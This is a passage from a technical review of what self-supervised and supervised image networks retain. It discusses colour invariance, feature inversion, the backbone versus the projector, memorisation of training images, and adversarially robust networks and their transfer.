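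These results show that poor colour in a reconstruction doesn't predict poor accuracy on flowers or food. The features may still have lost the colour, since the shape and texture of a flower may be enough to identify it, and DeepCluster-v2's features may be better in other ways. Testing this requires networks that differ only in their augmentations.

### Changing only the augmentations

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained MoCo-v2 on ImageNet three times, once with the standard augmentations, once with only cropping and flipping, and once with only colour jitter, greyscale and blur. They then changed the hue of 1,000 photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the features before and after, where 1 means the change had no effect.

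| Pretraining | Similarity after a hue change | Similarity after turning grey | Flowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, standard augmentations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 83% |
| MoCo-v2, cropping and flipping only | 0.42 | 0.65 | 74% |
| MoCo-v2, colour changes and blur only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.81 | 86% |

This is strong support for the first half of the conjecture. Without the colour augmentations, the same method produced features that were even more sensitive to hue than the supervised ones. (The network without them also trained without blur, but blur is an unlikely reason for a difference in hue.)

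Features can contain colour information even if changing an image's colours barely affects them. Ericsson and Gouk also used non-linear regression to predict the colours in computer-generated scenes from the features. For the network trained only on colour changes and blur, the $R^2$ was 0.88 for the background colour, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.56 for the object's colour and 0.22 for the spotlight's. For the network trained only on cropping and flipping, it was at least 0.91 for all three.

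The deep image prior, like pixel descent on AlexNet, may produce the wrong hue when hue barely affects the features. Wrong colours in a reconstruction are therefore good evidence that colour has little effect on the features, but weaker evidence that the features contain no colour information.

#### Greyscale and realistic lighting

*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) varied the colour augmentation more finely. It used SimSiam, a self-supervised method that, like BYOL, doesn't push different images apart. The paper's own augmentation, Planckian jitter, recolours a photograph as if it were lit by anything from a warm lamp to a blue sky, and also alters brightness and contrast. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for small networks pretrained on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide.

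| Colour augmentation | CIFAR-100 | Flowers, 32 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 36.5 |
| Colour jitter | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Colour jitter and random greyscale (standard) | 59.9 | 30.0 |
| Planckian jitter | 47.3 | 42.8 |

Zini and colleagues found that colour jitter alone made almost no difference, but adding random greyscale raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points and lowered it on Flowers by 7. They also compared how strongly each neuron in the last layer responded to coloured patches and to grey copies of them. The standard augmentations left far fewer colour-sensitive neurons, and removing random greyscale brought many of them back. So greyscale seems to matter more than jitter, at least in this setting, although they didn't report a run with greyscale and no jitter.

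On images 224 pixels wide, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the result for flowers reversed, with the standard augmentations reaching 93.2% and Planckian jitter 90.3%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are so informative at this size that colour adds little. Planckian jitter still did better on a dataset of textures, with 77.4% compared with 71.4% for the standard augmentations.

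They then joined the features of the two networks into one longer vector. As a control, they did the same with two networks trained with the standard augmentations. The mixed pair did better on textures (80.5% against 73.5%) and on fruit and vegetables (74.7% against 70.6%), but hardly better on flowers (94.0% against 93.1%). The standard features therefore lack something that a linear classifier can use, very probably colour, and how much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. The warning was reasonable, but Flowers at full size is a poor test of it.

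#### Inversion of MoCo-v2

Neither of these papers inverted its networks. Appalaraju, Zhu and colleagues (2020) inverted MoCo-v2 with the deep image prior in *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning*. They report that the backbone's features kept most of the colour, even after pooling, but they give only a few example pictures and no colour score. The projector's output kept only the most distinctive content, as did the features of a network trained without a projector.

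The projector may therefore provide much of the invariance that the loss requires, leaving more colour information in the backbone. RCDM's samples also suggest that backbones keep colour. The errors in the comparison of 14 networks fit this idea. PCL-v1 and PCL-v2 trained for the same number of epochs with the same kinds of colour augmentation, but PCL-v2 added a projector and blur. Its red error was 3,008, against 4,598 for PCL-v1.

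Appalaraju and colleagues also trained networks with colour jitter at an eighth, a quarter, half and all of its usual strength. As the jitter got stronger, MoCo-v2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 63.1% to 64.3%, while a supervised network's fell from 75.8% to 74.6%. They reported only accuracy for these networks. Inverting the networks' features would show whether stronger jitter makes the reconstructed colours worse for both kinds of training.

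### Why the two inversion studies disagree

Zhao et al. and Ericsson et al. agree that contrastive networks reconstruct hue badly, but they disagree about which reconstructions are closer to the originals overall. Their study designs differ in several ways.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Ericsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Not specified; the one in their detection tests had strong colour augmentation | PyTorch's standard network, with mild colour augmentation |
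| Self-supervised networks scored | MoCo | 13, including MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v2 |
| Images | 1,000 from ImageNet | From 15 other datasets |
| Network behind the perceptual distance | SqueezeNet | AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet |
| SqueezeNet distance, MoCo | 5.59 | 0.53 (v1), 0.45 (v2) |
| SqueezeNet distance, supervised | 6.43 | 0.37 |

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the supervised networks in the two studies were trained with different colour augmentation. If Zhao and colleagues inverted the supervised network from their detection tests, it had been trained with the same jitter and greyscale as MoCo and had probably lost colour too. MoCo would then have ranked higher because its reconstructions were more complete. In the later study, only the supervised network had been trained without heavy colour augmentation, and its better colour may have outweighed any missing regions.

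The choice of images could also reverse the ranking. Supervised training on ImageNet teaches a network to ignore differences within ImageNet's classes, so the network may discard more from an ImageNet photograph than from an aircraft photograph or an X-ray that fits no class well. Ericsson and colleagues show one reconstruction per dataset and describe these as the complete examples, so their averages may cover as few as 15 images. With so few, two or three unusual images could change the order of networks with similar scores.

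The choice of self-supervised network is a less likely explanation, because all 13 did worse than the supervised one. The network used to compute the perceptual distance can't explain the reversal by itself either, since the supervised reconstructions were closest under AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. But the two studies can't have computed the SqueezeNet distance in the same way, because the earlier study's values are more than ten times as large. Zhao and colleagues may have left out the channel weights that LPIPS derives from human judgments. Those weights affect how much a wrong colour adds to the distance, so omitting them could also have contributed to the reversal.

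The disagreement is also smaller than the perceptual distances suggest, because MoCo-v2 had a slightly lower average pixel error than the supervised network in the later study too. Ericsson and colleagues covered small patches of each photograph and measured how much the features changed. For the supervised network, 43.9% of positions had an above-average effect, compared with 45.4% for MoCo-v2 and 49.5% for SwAV. This fits Zhao's claim that supervised features depend on smaller parts of the picture, though the difference from MoCo-v2 is slight and two of the self-supervised networks, InfoMin and PCL-v1, had lower figures than the supervised network.

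A simple check would be to convert the originals and reconstructions to greyscale before scoring them. If MoCo-v2 then scored higher than the supervised network on the later study's images, colour would explain the conflict, and both studies' findings could be correct.

### Colour in recent encoders

Recent work has looked at colour in larger encoders, mostly without inversion. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes to predict an object's colour from each layer of five frozen transformers, including DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. The probes were tested on new kinds of object, so they couldn't succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow. Probe accuracy dropped when the researchers removed the visible colour from the images, so the features must have contained some of it.

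Heavy augmentation can still make a current system ignore colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested models that control a robot from camera images. On one set of tasks, turning the images grey cut the ordinary model's success rate from 81.2% to zero. On another set, a model trained with simple augmentations against lighting changes had almost the same success rate with colour and grey images, about 90%. The tasks rarely required telling apart objects of the same shape by colour, so the model could ignore colour with little loss of performance. This was not self-supervised pretraining, and the test measured only whether the robot's actions depended on colour, so some layers may still have encoded it.

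The closest recent evidence from reconstructions is for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) reconstructed images from its frozen features, with and without a small extra encoder trained to supply missing detail. Without the extra encoder, the example reconstructions were noticeably worse, especially in colour and fine detail. For an image 256 pixels wide, DINOv3's feature map has half as many numbers as the image, so it should have ample room for an object's overall colour. Colour augmentation during training is a plausible reason for the poor colour, but confirming this would require training the same encoder without it and reconstructing the same images.

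## What the backbone and the projector retain

Self-supervised training applies the loss to the projector's output, but people reuse the backbone. Bordes and colleagues trained separate RCDM generators on backbone and projector features to sample images from each and see which part of the network had become invariant.

### Samples from the two parts

DINO's projector reduces the backbone's 2,048 numbers to 256, and SimCLR's reduces them to 128. For each photograph, Bordes and colleagues computed the backbone and projector vectors and generated several images from each vector.

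The backbone samples hardly differed from one another, with an animal keeping its pose and size and the background staying much the same. The projector samples shared only a general subject, and some showed an animal of a different class. Samples from a supervised network's backbone varied by an amount between these two. Their backgrounds varied a lot, which fits the missing regions that Zhao and colleagues saw in supervised reconstructions. Bordes and colleagues also inverted pooled features with the deep image prior, and found it much harder to tell from those pictures than from the samples that the supervised network ignored the background.

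Among the self-supervised methods, SimCLR's backbone samples varied more than Dino's. The Barlow Twins projector outputs 8,192 numbers, more than its backbone, and samples from the two looked similar except that the projector's varied more in colour. Narrowness may explain some of the information loss in the other projectors, but it can't explain all of it, because later experiments with projectors as wide as the backbone still found a large loss.

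Linear probes are also more accurate on the backbone than on the projector, by an amount that depends on the method. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained several networks on part of ImageNet and probed both layers. Accuracy fell from backbone to projector by 5.1 points for BYOL, 9.9 for SimCLR and at least 14.9 for Barlow Twins. The drop for Barlow Twins was the largest of the three, even though Bordes and colleagues' samples from its backbone and projector had looked similar. Those samples came from different networks, but the contrast suggests that a projector can keep information in a form that a generator can use but a linear classifier can't.

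The samples can also show why a linear probe has low confidence in some classifications. Bordes and colleagues picked the validation photographs that a probe classified with the most and the least confidence. The samples for each high-confidence photograph all belonged to one class, while those for each low-confidence photograph belonged to several.

### Do the samples follow a change to the photograph?

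To test for invariance more directly, Bordes and colleagues changed the input:

1. Alter a photograph in one way, for example by turning it grey.
2. Compute the features of the altered photograph.
3. Draw samples from those features and see whether they show the alteration.

The generator receives only the features and random noise, so if greying the photograph consistently turns the samples grey, the features must have changed in a way the generator can use.

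| Change to the photograph | Samples from the backbone | Samples from the projector |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in or out | Follow the change | Follow the change |
| Turning it grey | Follow the change | Don't follow |
| Changing the background colours | Follow the change | Mostly don't follow |
| Shifting it vertically | Don't follow | Don't follow |

The Dino and SimCLR backbones retained information about scale, colour and whether an image was greyscale, although training had pushed the network to ignore all three. The supervised backbone retained this information too. SimCLR's projector still retained some information about the background, while Dino's responded to little besides scale.

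The result for vertical shifts is probably weak evidence about the effects of training, because pooling would make even an untrained ResNet's features change little when an object moves, as long as it stays in the picture.

Bordes and colleagues describe the findings as "debunking an often restated but mistaken belief" that backbones are invariant to their augmentations. The belief is mistaken if invariance means that the features don't change at all, but the change can be very small. Ericsson and Gouk measured a cosine similarity of 0.96 between a standard MoCo-v2's features for colour photographs and for their grey copies, which corresponds to an angle of only about 16 degrees. A trained generator can still detect such a change if its direction is consistent.

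The table is based on a handful of pictures. The main figure shows three samples for each network and each change to a single photograph. An appendix adds more photographs and methods, and a separate check on images unlike those in ImageNet gave the same impression for Dino. Bordes and colleagues measured how closely the samples matched their target features, but not how often the samples followed a change. For greyscale, this would be easy to do by measuring the colour saturation of samples from a few thousand photographs and their grey copies.

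#### Finding out why a network failed

Bordes and colleagues also used RCDM on a network whose features generalized poorly. They trained it with VICReg, using cropping as the only augmentation. VICReg is a self-supervised method whose loss combines a term for matching the features of two views of an image with terms that stop all images from getting the same features. A linear probe on the network's features reached about 95% accuracy on the training photographs but only about 20% on new ones.

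The network apparently did badly because it had learned to match crops by colour and texture. Samples conditioned on a photograph of a guitar had the guitar's colours but none of its shape. Chen and colleagues added colour distortion to prevent this shortcut. Leaving out colour augmentation doesn't always do this much damage, since MoCo-v2 did far better with only cropping and flipping in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

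In normal VICReg training, the network also seems to learn colour first. Bordes and colleagues trained a new generator for each of three network checkpoints, taken after 1, 5 and 50 epochs. Given the one-epoch network's features for a photograph of a parrot, the generator produced images of vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five epochs, shapes were already better defined.

### Adversarial changes

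An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Bordes and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that makes a chosen class more likely. With "lion" as the target class and a loss $\ell$ that is low when the classifier predicts it, the altered image is

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, \text{lion})\right)$$

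where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. For the self-supervised networks, the attack went through a linear classifier trained on the frozen backbone.

In one experiment, a photograph of a dog was altered and images were sampled from its new features. With the supervised network, the samples showed lions even when the alteration was too small to notice. With SimCLR and SwAV, they still showed dogs until the alteration was plainly visible, although the classifier sometimes named another breed.

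The classifier's wrong answer could come from its final linear layer alone, whereas a sampled lion means that the features themselves have moved to the region from which the generator produces lions. This test is not enough to show that self-supervised features are more robust in general, because it uses one fast attack on a few photographs. An attack that takes many small steps might have moved the self-supervised features as well.

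### Removing the dog and keeping its clothes

Bordes and colleagues then edited the features directly. In a ResNet-50, the last operation before pooling replaces negative values with zero, so a pooled feature is exactly zero when its channel is inactive at every position. This gives a simple way to find which features similar photographs have in common:

1. Take the SimCLR features of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes.
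2. Find the photographs with the most similar features.
3. Identify the features that are most often non-zero in this group.
4. Set those features to zero and sample from the result.

The samples showed various clothes but no dog or background. The dog in the original photograph was the only one in its group wearing clothes, so the features the group shared described the dogs and their surroundings, and the clothes depended on the remaining features. When Bordes and colleagues filled the zeroed positions with values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, the generator produced that dog in various clothes. These differed from the clothes in the original photograph, so the remaining features recorded that there were clothes but apparently not exactly which ones.

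Zeroing features removes different content depending on what the neighbouring photographs happen to share, so these results don't show that the network has one set of features for objects and another for backgrounds. In a second example, zeroing the most common features removed the background and left the dog, while zeroing the least common ones kept the background and changed the dog's breed.

An edited vector may also be one that no real photograph would produce. The generator was not trained on such vectors, yet it still returns an image. Running the samples back through SimCLR would show whether the zeroed features had stayed near zero, but Bordes and colleagues report no such measurement for this test. They call the method a simple heuristic and found that it worked less well on supervised networks.

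### Why discarding the projector helps

If the backbone contains more of the image than the projector, we would expect it to serve more tasks. But more information doesn't guarantee better accuracy, since a classifier might benefit from features that ignore irrelevant changes. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) argues that removing the projector helps because the network is trained on one task and used for another. The last layers specialise in the training task, so the best place to cut the network depends on how much the new task differs from it.

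They added a three-layer projector to a ResNet-50 and trained a linear probe at every layer. Each projector layer outputs 2,048 numbers, as the backbone does. In the self-supervised networks, probe accuracy fell by up to about 30 points between the backbone and the last projector layer. A supervised network with the same projector did best at its last layer on ImageNet, where the probe tested the same task the network was trained on.

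An experiment with computer-generated scenes shows the same thing for individual properties. Each scene contained an object on a floor under a spotlight, and the researchers controlled the object's rotation, the floor's colour and the light's colour and position. In a supervised network trained to predict rotation, rotation was easiest to read from the last layer, but the light's position was easiest to read three to five layers earlier. In a SimCLR network, every property was easiest to read before the projector. Rotation was easiest to read from the backbone's fourth and last block, and the light's colour from the third.

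#### Changing what counts as a pair

The strongest evidence comes from changing the training task while keeping SimCLR's loss, which normally pulls together two views of one photograph. In one version, Bordes and colleagues paired each photograph with a close neighbour in the feature space of another self-supervised network. In another, they paired photographs of the same class.

The backbone did much better than the projector on ImageNet when the network was trained on ordinary pairs, but the projector did better when the pairs were images from the same class. Pairing neighbouring images, which needed no labels, reduced the backbone's advantage on several datasets. All three versions used the same loss function, so the projector's poor results come from what the pairs train the network to ignore.

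RCDM samples from each layer fit this account. When the network was trained on ordinary pairs, samples from the backbone kept the breed of a golden retriever, but those from the last projector layers didn't. When it was trained on class pairs, samples from every layer kept the breed. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, so a network trained on class pairs has to distinguish them. The samples show only one dog, though, so the probe results are the main evidence.

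This resembles the "task misalignment" that Zhao and colleagues proposed for supervised pretraining and detection, but here augmentations rather than class labels remove the details that the new task needs.

#### Where to cut

Keeping the first projector layer sometimes works better than discarding the whole projector. For SimCLR with a ResNet, the backbone was best for ImageNet, but the first projector layer was best for satellite pictures, computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and ImageNet when the probe had only 1% of the labels. With a vision transformer instead, the first projector layer was best for ImageNet itself.

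The layer also matters for supervised networks. In a network trained on 250 ImageNet classes, the projector was best for new photographs of those classes, but an earlier layer was best for classes the network hadn't seen. Another network, trained on all of ImageNet, was tested on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. The backbone, which is the usual choice for self-supervised networks, had the highest average error of the four layers, at 63.3, compared with 59.0 at the last projector layer and 58.0 at the first.

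Results at one layer are a poor guide to results at another. When Bordes and colleagues varied settings such as SimCLR's temperature, accuracy changed a lot at the projector but hardly at all at the backbone. Anyone reusing a frozen network can train a linear probe at several layers, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. These experiments mostly concern classification with frozen features. Fine-tuning changes the backbone too, and may make the choice of layer less important.

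### Checking what a network predicted

Some newer self-supervised methods ask the network to predict the features of a hidden part of an image. They are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, and *I-JEPA* is the version for still images. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes three components. A context encoder turns the visible part of the input into features, a target encoder does the same for the hidden part, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second:

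$$\hat{s}_y = g_\phi(s_x, z)$$

Here $s_x$ is the context encoder's output, $z$ specifies which region to predict, and $\hat{s}_y$ is the prediction. Training compares $\hat{s}_y$ with the target encoder's features, never with the hidden pixels. *ACT-JEPA* (2025), which adapts the design to systems that choose actions, notes that this is meant to make the features more abstract.

It also means nobody can see what the network predicted. A low loss shows that $\hat{s}_y$ is close to the target, but not whether the prediction includes the shape of a missing head or just the texture of fur. The I-JEPA paper, *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, therefore uses RCDM to turn predictions into pictures. The researchers averaged the predictor's output over the hidden region, gave the average to a generator trained for 300,000 steps, and drew several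 samples with different noise.

These samples need more careful interpretation than samples from a backbone because they can vary for two reasons. The predictor may have failed to infer a property from the visible part of the image, or the target encoder may never have recorded it. Suppose the samples show a dog's head in several colours. If samples from the target encoder's own features for that head also vary in colour, the encoder didn't record the colour, and if they don't, the predictor failed to infer it. The I-JEPA researchers also decoded pooled features from the target encoder, which provides this kind of baseline.

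A realistic picture also doesn't prove that the predicted features were realistic. If a hidden head could face left or right and the training loss is a squared distance, the best prediction is the average of the two sets of features, just as a trained decoder's best output is an average image. That average may not match the features of any real head, but a generator can still turn it into a sharp picture. Averaging features over the region also discards the position of each part, so the pictures can't show whether the predictor got the layout right.

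### Testing for memorised training images

The studies so far examined what a network's features record about the image it receives. Meehan and colleagues asked whether features can also contain something absent from the image that the network remembers from training. They gave a network a patch of water cropped from a training photograph of a black swan. The features led to pictures of a black swan, even though the swan was outside the crop.

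A network could guess this without having memorised the photograph, since water often appears with water birds. Meehan and colleagues separated memory from guessing by comparing two networks:

1. Split ImageNet's training photographs into three separate sets, $A$, $B$ and $X$.
2. Train one network on $A$ and another on $B$ in the same way.
3. Take a photograph from $A$ and cut out the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap a box around any object.
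4. Compute the crop's features with the first network and find the photographs in $X$ with the most similar features. Their labels give a guess at the missing object.
5. Repeat step 4 with the second network, which never saw the photograph.

If both networks lead to the right label, it can probably be inferred from the background, but if only the first network does, that network has probably memorised the photograph. Meehan and colleagues ran the main test on about 150,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs because only those have bounding boxes.

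They summarise the result in a déjà vu score. For each network, they take the fraction $p$ of photographs on which its neighbours in $X$ agree most about the label, and compute the accuracy on those. The score is the difference:

$$\mathrm{DV}_p = \mathrm{acc}_A(p) - \mathrm{acc}_B(p)$$

With $p$ at 20%, the score varied widely between training methods. The table also gives the linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

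| Training | Déjà vu score | Probe on projector | Probe on backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 54.3 | 59.4 |
| Supervised | 8.9 | 55.3 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 44.2 | 54.1 |
| Barlow Twins and VICReg | 30.5 to 33.2 | 33.7 to 40.3 | 54.4 to 55.2 |

SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg have almost the same accuracy at the backbone but very different memorisation scores, so ordinary evaluation wouldn't reveal the memorisation. The usual warning sign is a gap between a probe's accuracy on training photographs and its lower accuracy on new ones, but that didn't reveal it either. When Meehan and colleagues trained VICReg for 1,000 epochs instead of 250, its memorisation score rose from under 10 to over 30, while the gap changed by only a few points. When they used 500,000 training photographs instead of 100,000, the score stayed about the same, but the gap shrank by more than half.

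For the 1% of photographs on which the neighbours agreed most, the VICReg network trained on them led to the right label nearly 95% of the time. Across all the photographs tested, that network alone succeeded on more than 15%. The other network alone succeeded on under 5%, which must be luck because it was not trained on them. Meehan and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first and conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of the photographs.

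#### Why the projector memorises more

Most of these results come from the projector. VICReg's score fell considerably towards the backbone, even though the projector retains less about an image. The loss may explain this, because it trains the projector to give the same vector to any two crops of a photograph, including one that contains only water and one that contains only the swan. A network can do this for a common pairing by learning that the two tend to occur together, but for an unusual pairing it has to memorize that this water goes with this swan. Training with this loss can therefore add information about an object that the crop doesn't contain, even as it removes pose and colour from the projector's output.

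Discarding the projector is thus the easiest way to reduce the problem, but Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training photographs from backbones with low scores. Increasing the weight of VICReg's matching term also lowered the score, with little effect on probe accuracy, and VICReg's recommended weight gave nearly the highest score. This partly conflicts with the explanation above, since a heavier matching term should add to the pressure. Meehan and colleagues say they can't yet explain why some settings lead to so much memorisation.

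Fine-tuning a VICReg network to classify the photographs it had been pretrained on helped only briefly. The score fell at first, began rising after five epochs, and was almost back to its original level after 20. Because fine-tuning taught the network those photographs' labels directly, the later rise may be new memorisation rather than a return of the old.

#### What the sampled pictures add

These numbers all come from the labels of neighbouring photographs, so none of them depends on RCDM. Meehan and colleagues used RCDM to look for details that the labels don't cover. They used the projector to find a crop's neighbours in $X$, averaged the neighbours' backbone features, and gave the average to an RCDM trained on $X$.

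The generator had never seen the photograph of the swan, so it can't have memorised that bird. But it builds its picture from the features of neighbouring photographs, and the picture shows what they have in common. It can show that the missing object was a black swan, and perhaps the swan's usual colour and posture, but not a mark that only this swan had.

The neighbours can be more specific than ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but the nearest photographs in $X$ to background crops from badger photographs all showed the same species, European or American, as the photograph the crop came from. The paper illustrates this with four photographs and doesn't report how often it happens.

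## Adversarially robust networks, invertibility and transfer

Inverting a network's features normally requires an image prior, but plain gradient descent from noise can recover recognisable images from the features of adversarially robust networks. Robust networks also transfer better than ordinary ones to some new tasks, even though they are less accurate on their training task. An obvious explanation is that their features retain more information about the image.

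### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on labelled photographs. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph within a small distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of that change. For each batch of photographs, training works like this:

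1. Change the pixels of each photograph slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the total change is now larger than $\varepsilon$, scale it back to $\varepsilon$.
3. Repeat these two steps several times.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took seven steps per batch with $\varepsilon = 3$, for pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image 224 pixels wide, alters each value by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

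Training on random noise would be much less demanding than training on adversarial perturbations of the same size. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) explain that changing an ordinary network's answer takes a lot of random noise, but only a tiny change in the right direction. Engstrom and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 0.1% under attack. Their robust ResNet-50 reached 57.9% on unaltered photographs and 35.2% under attack.

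### Inversion without a prior

Engstrom and colleagues inverted the features just before the final classifying layer. They started from an image $x_1$, which was either another photograph or random noise, and looked for a change that would give it the features of a target photograph $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \|f(x_1+\delta) - f(x_2)\|_2$$

The search ran for 10,000 steps with no smoothness penalty and no generator. With a robust network, every starting image shown led to a result that resembled the target but was not an exact copy. With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph, and searches that began from noise produced nothing recognisable.

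The robust network's features also gave good reconstructions of photographs from classes it had not trained on, and of structured random patterns. A network that recorded only an object's class couldn't do this. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no score for how closely they match the originals.

The inversion method has no image prior, but Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training itself as a prior on the features. The bias toward natural-looking images comes from the network's weights instead of the inversion method. This makes the pictures more faithful to the robust network, but they don't show what an ordinary network keeps, even one with the same architecture and training photographs. A researcher therefore can't diagnose an existing network by inverting a robust one in its place.

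Robust networks also invert well with a trained generator. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* reconstructed images from a classifier's logits, the class scores before they become probabilities. With a robust classifier, the reconstructions could be mistaken for the originals at a glance. The generator doesn't use the classifier's gradients to search for each image, so the good results can't come only from an easier search. But the generator learns a prior from its training photographs.

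#### Matching the features with the wrong image

A simplified example shows how an image can match a photograph's features without looking like it. Suppose that a feature depends on the strength $u$ of a visible pattern, such as the outline of a dog, and the strength $v$ of a texture that is too faint to notice at low strengths:

$$h = u + 100v$$

The starting image has neither pattern, so $u = v = 0$. The target photograph has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, which gives $h = 10$. Gradient descent changes $v$ a hundred times as fast as $u$, because the feature is a hundred times as sensitive to $v$. It ends at about $u = 0.001$ and $v = 0.1$, where the feature matches the target's but the image has no visible outline.

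Adversarial training discourages this sensitivity, because an attacker could use the faint texture to change the feature greatly. If training reduces the weight on $v$ from 100 to 0.1, the same search ends at about $u = 9.9$ and $v = 1$, so matching the feature now requires most of the outline.

A real search must match 2,048 features but can adjust 150,528 pixel values. Engstrom and colleagues tested how far the image had to move by limiting its distance from the starting photograph. With the ordinary network, the search came close to the target features while the image stayed near the photograph. With the robust network, the search couldn't match them closely until the limit was much larger than the $\varepsilon$ used in training. The effect of robust training therefore extends well beyond the small changes it directly protected against.

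In an ordinary network, an image can have almost the same features as the target and still look like the starting photograph. Inversion methods with a strong image prior rarely return such images, so their reconstructions can make the network's features appear to determine more of the visible content than they do.

### Robust networks on new tasks

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, each at nine levels of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 5 and once without adversarial training. They tested the networks on 12 classification datasets, first with linear probes and then with full fine-tuning.

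With frozen features, the best robust network beat the best ordinary one on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 points. Most of this advantage came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the gains were 14.2 and 21.1 points. The average gain on the other ten datasets was 2.7 points, and three of them had gains of less than 0.3 points. Full fine-tuning reduced the average gain over all 12 to 0.8 points.

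#### The best level of robustness

The best $\varepsilon$ varied widely from one dataset to another. The table gives accuracy with a frozen ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Best robust network | Robust, $\varepsilon = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 ($\varepsilon = 3$) | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 79.4 ($\varepsilon = 3$) | 79.4 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 41.8 ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 39.3 |
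| Cars | 44.5 | 47.3 ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | 40.3 |
| Bird species | 48.4 | 49.2 ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) | 37.1 |
| Food | 65.5 | 66.0 ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) | 58.9 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 91.3 ($\varepsilon = 0.03$) | 82.5 |

At $\varepsilon = 3$, the level that gave good inversions, the robust ResNet-50 did worse than the ordinary one on nine of the twelve datasets.

Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness helps transfer, but that the accompanying loss of ImageNet accuracy hurts it. To separate these effects, they trained six other architectures at $\varepsilon = 3$ and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better ($R^2 = 0.97$).

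Some of the smaller gains may have little to do with robustness. In the widest network, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.01 improved accuracy with frozen features from 57.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 65.0% to 69.3% on Food. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. The same increase in $\varepsilon$ had much less effect on the other three networks, so the widest ordinary network may have differed from its robust versions in some other way. This matters because the widest network supplied many of the best robust results. On Food, the best robust network was 3.6 points more accurate than the best ordinary one, but with a ResNet-50 the gain was only 0.5 points.

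#### Image resolution

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so Salman and colleagues had to enlarge them for networks trained on ImageNet. Enlarged images lack fine detail, so a network that is less sensitive to small changes should lose less. They tested this by shrinking the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The table shows results for frozen ResNet-50s on the original and rescaled images.

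| Dataset | Ordinary, original images | Robust ($\varepsilon = 3$), original images | Ordinary, shrunk images | Robust ($\varepsilon = 3$), shrunk images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 40.3 | 13.2 | 24.2 |

The subjects and labels stayed the same, but the ranking reversed on all four datasets. The large gains on CIFAR are therefore probably due more to resolution than to subject matter.

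#### Object detection

The best robust ResNet-50 also beat the ordinary one at object detection after fine-tuning on VOC or COCO. The comparison is somewhat biased towards robust pretraining, since Salman and colleagues tried 12 robust networks on VOC and only one ordinary network. All these networks had learned from class labels, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether labels harm localisation.

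#### Small training sets

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, studied how the benefit depends on the amount of new data. They fine-tuned one ordinary and three robust ResNet-50s, all pretrained on ImageNet. In each, they fine-tuned the final classifier and between zero and nine of the last blocks, which have three convolutional layers each. The table compares the ordinary network with the robust one trained at $\varepsilon = 3$, after fine-tuning three blocks. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

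| Training images | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 51.9 |
| 400 | 37.3 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 71.7 |
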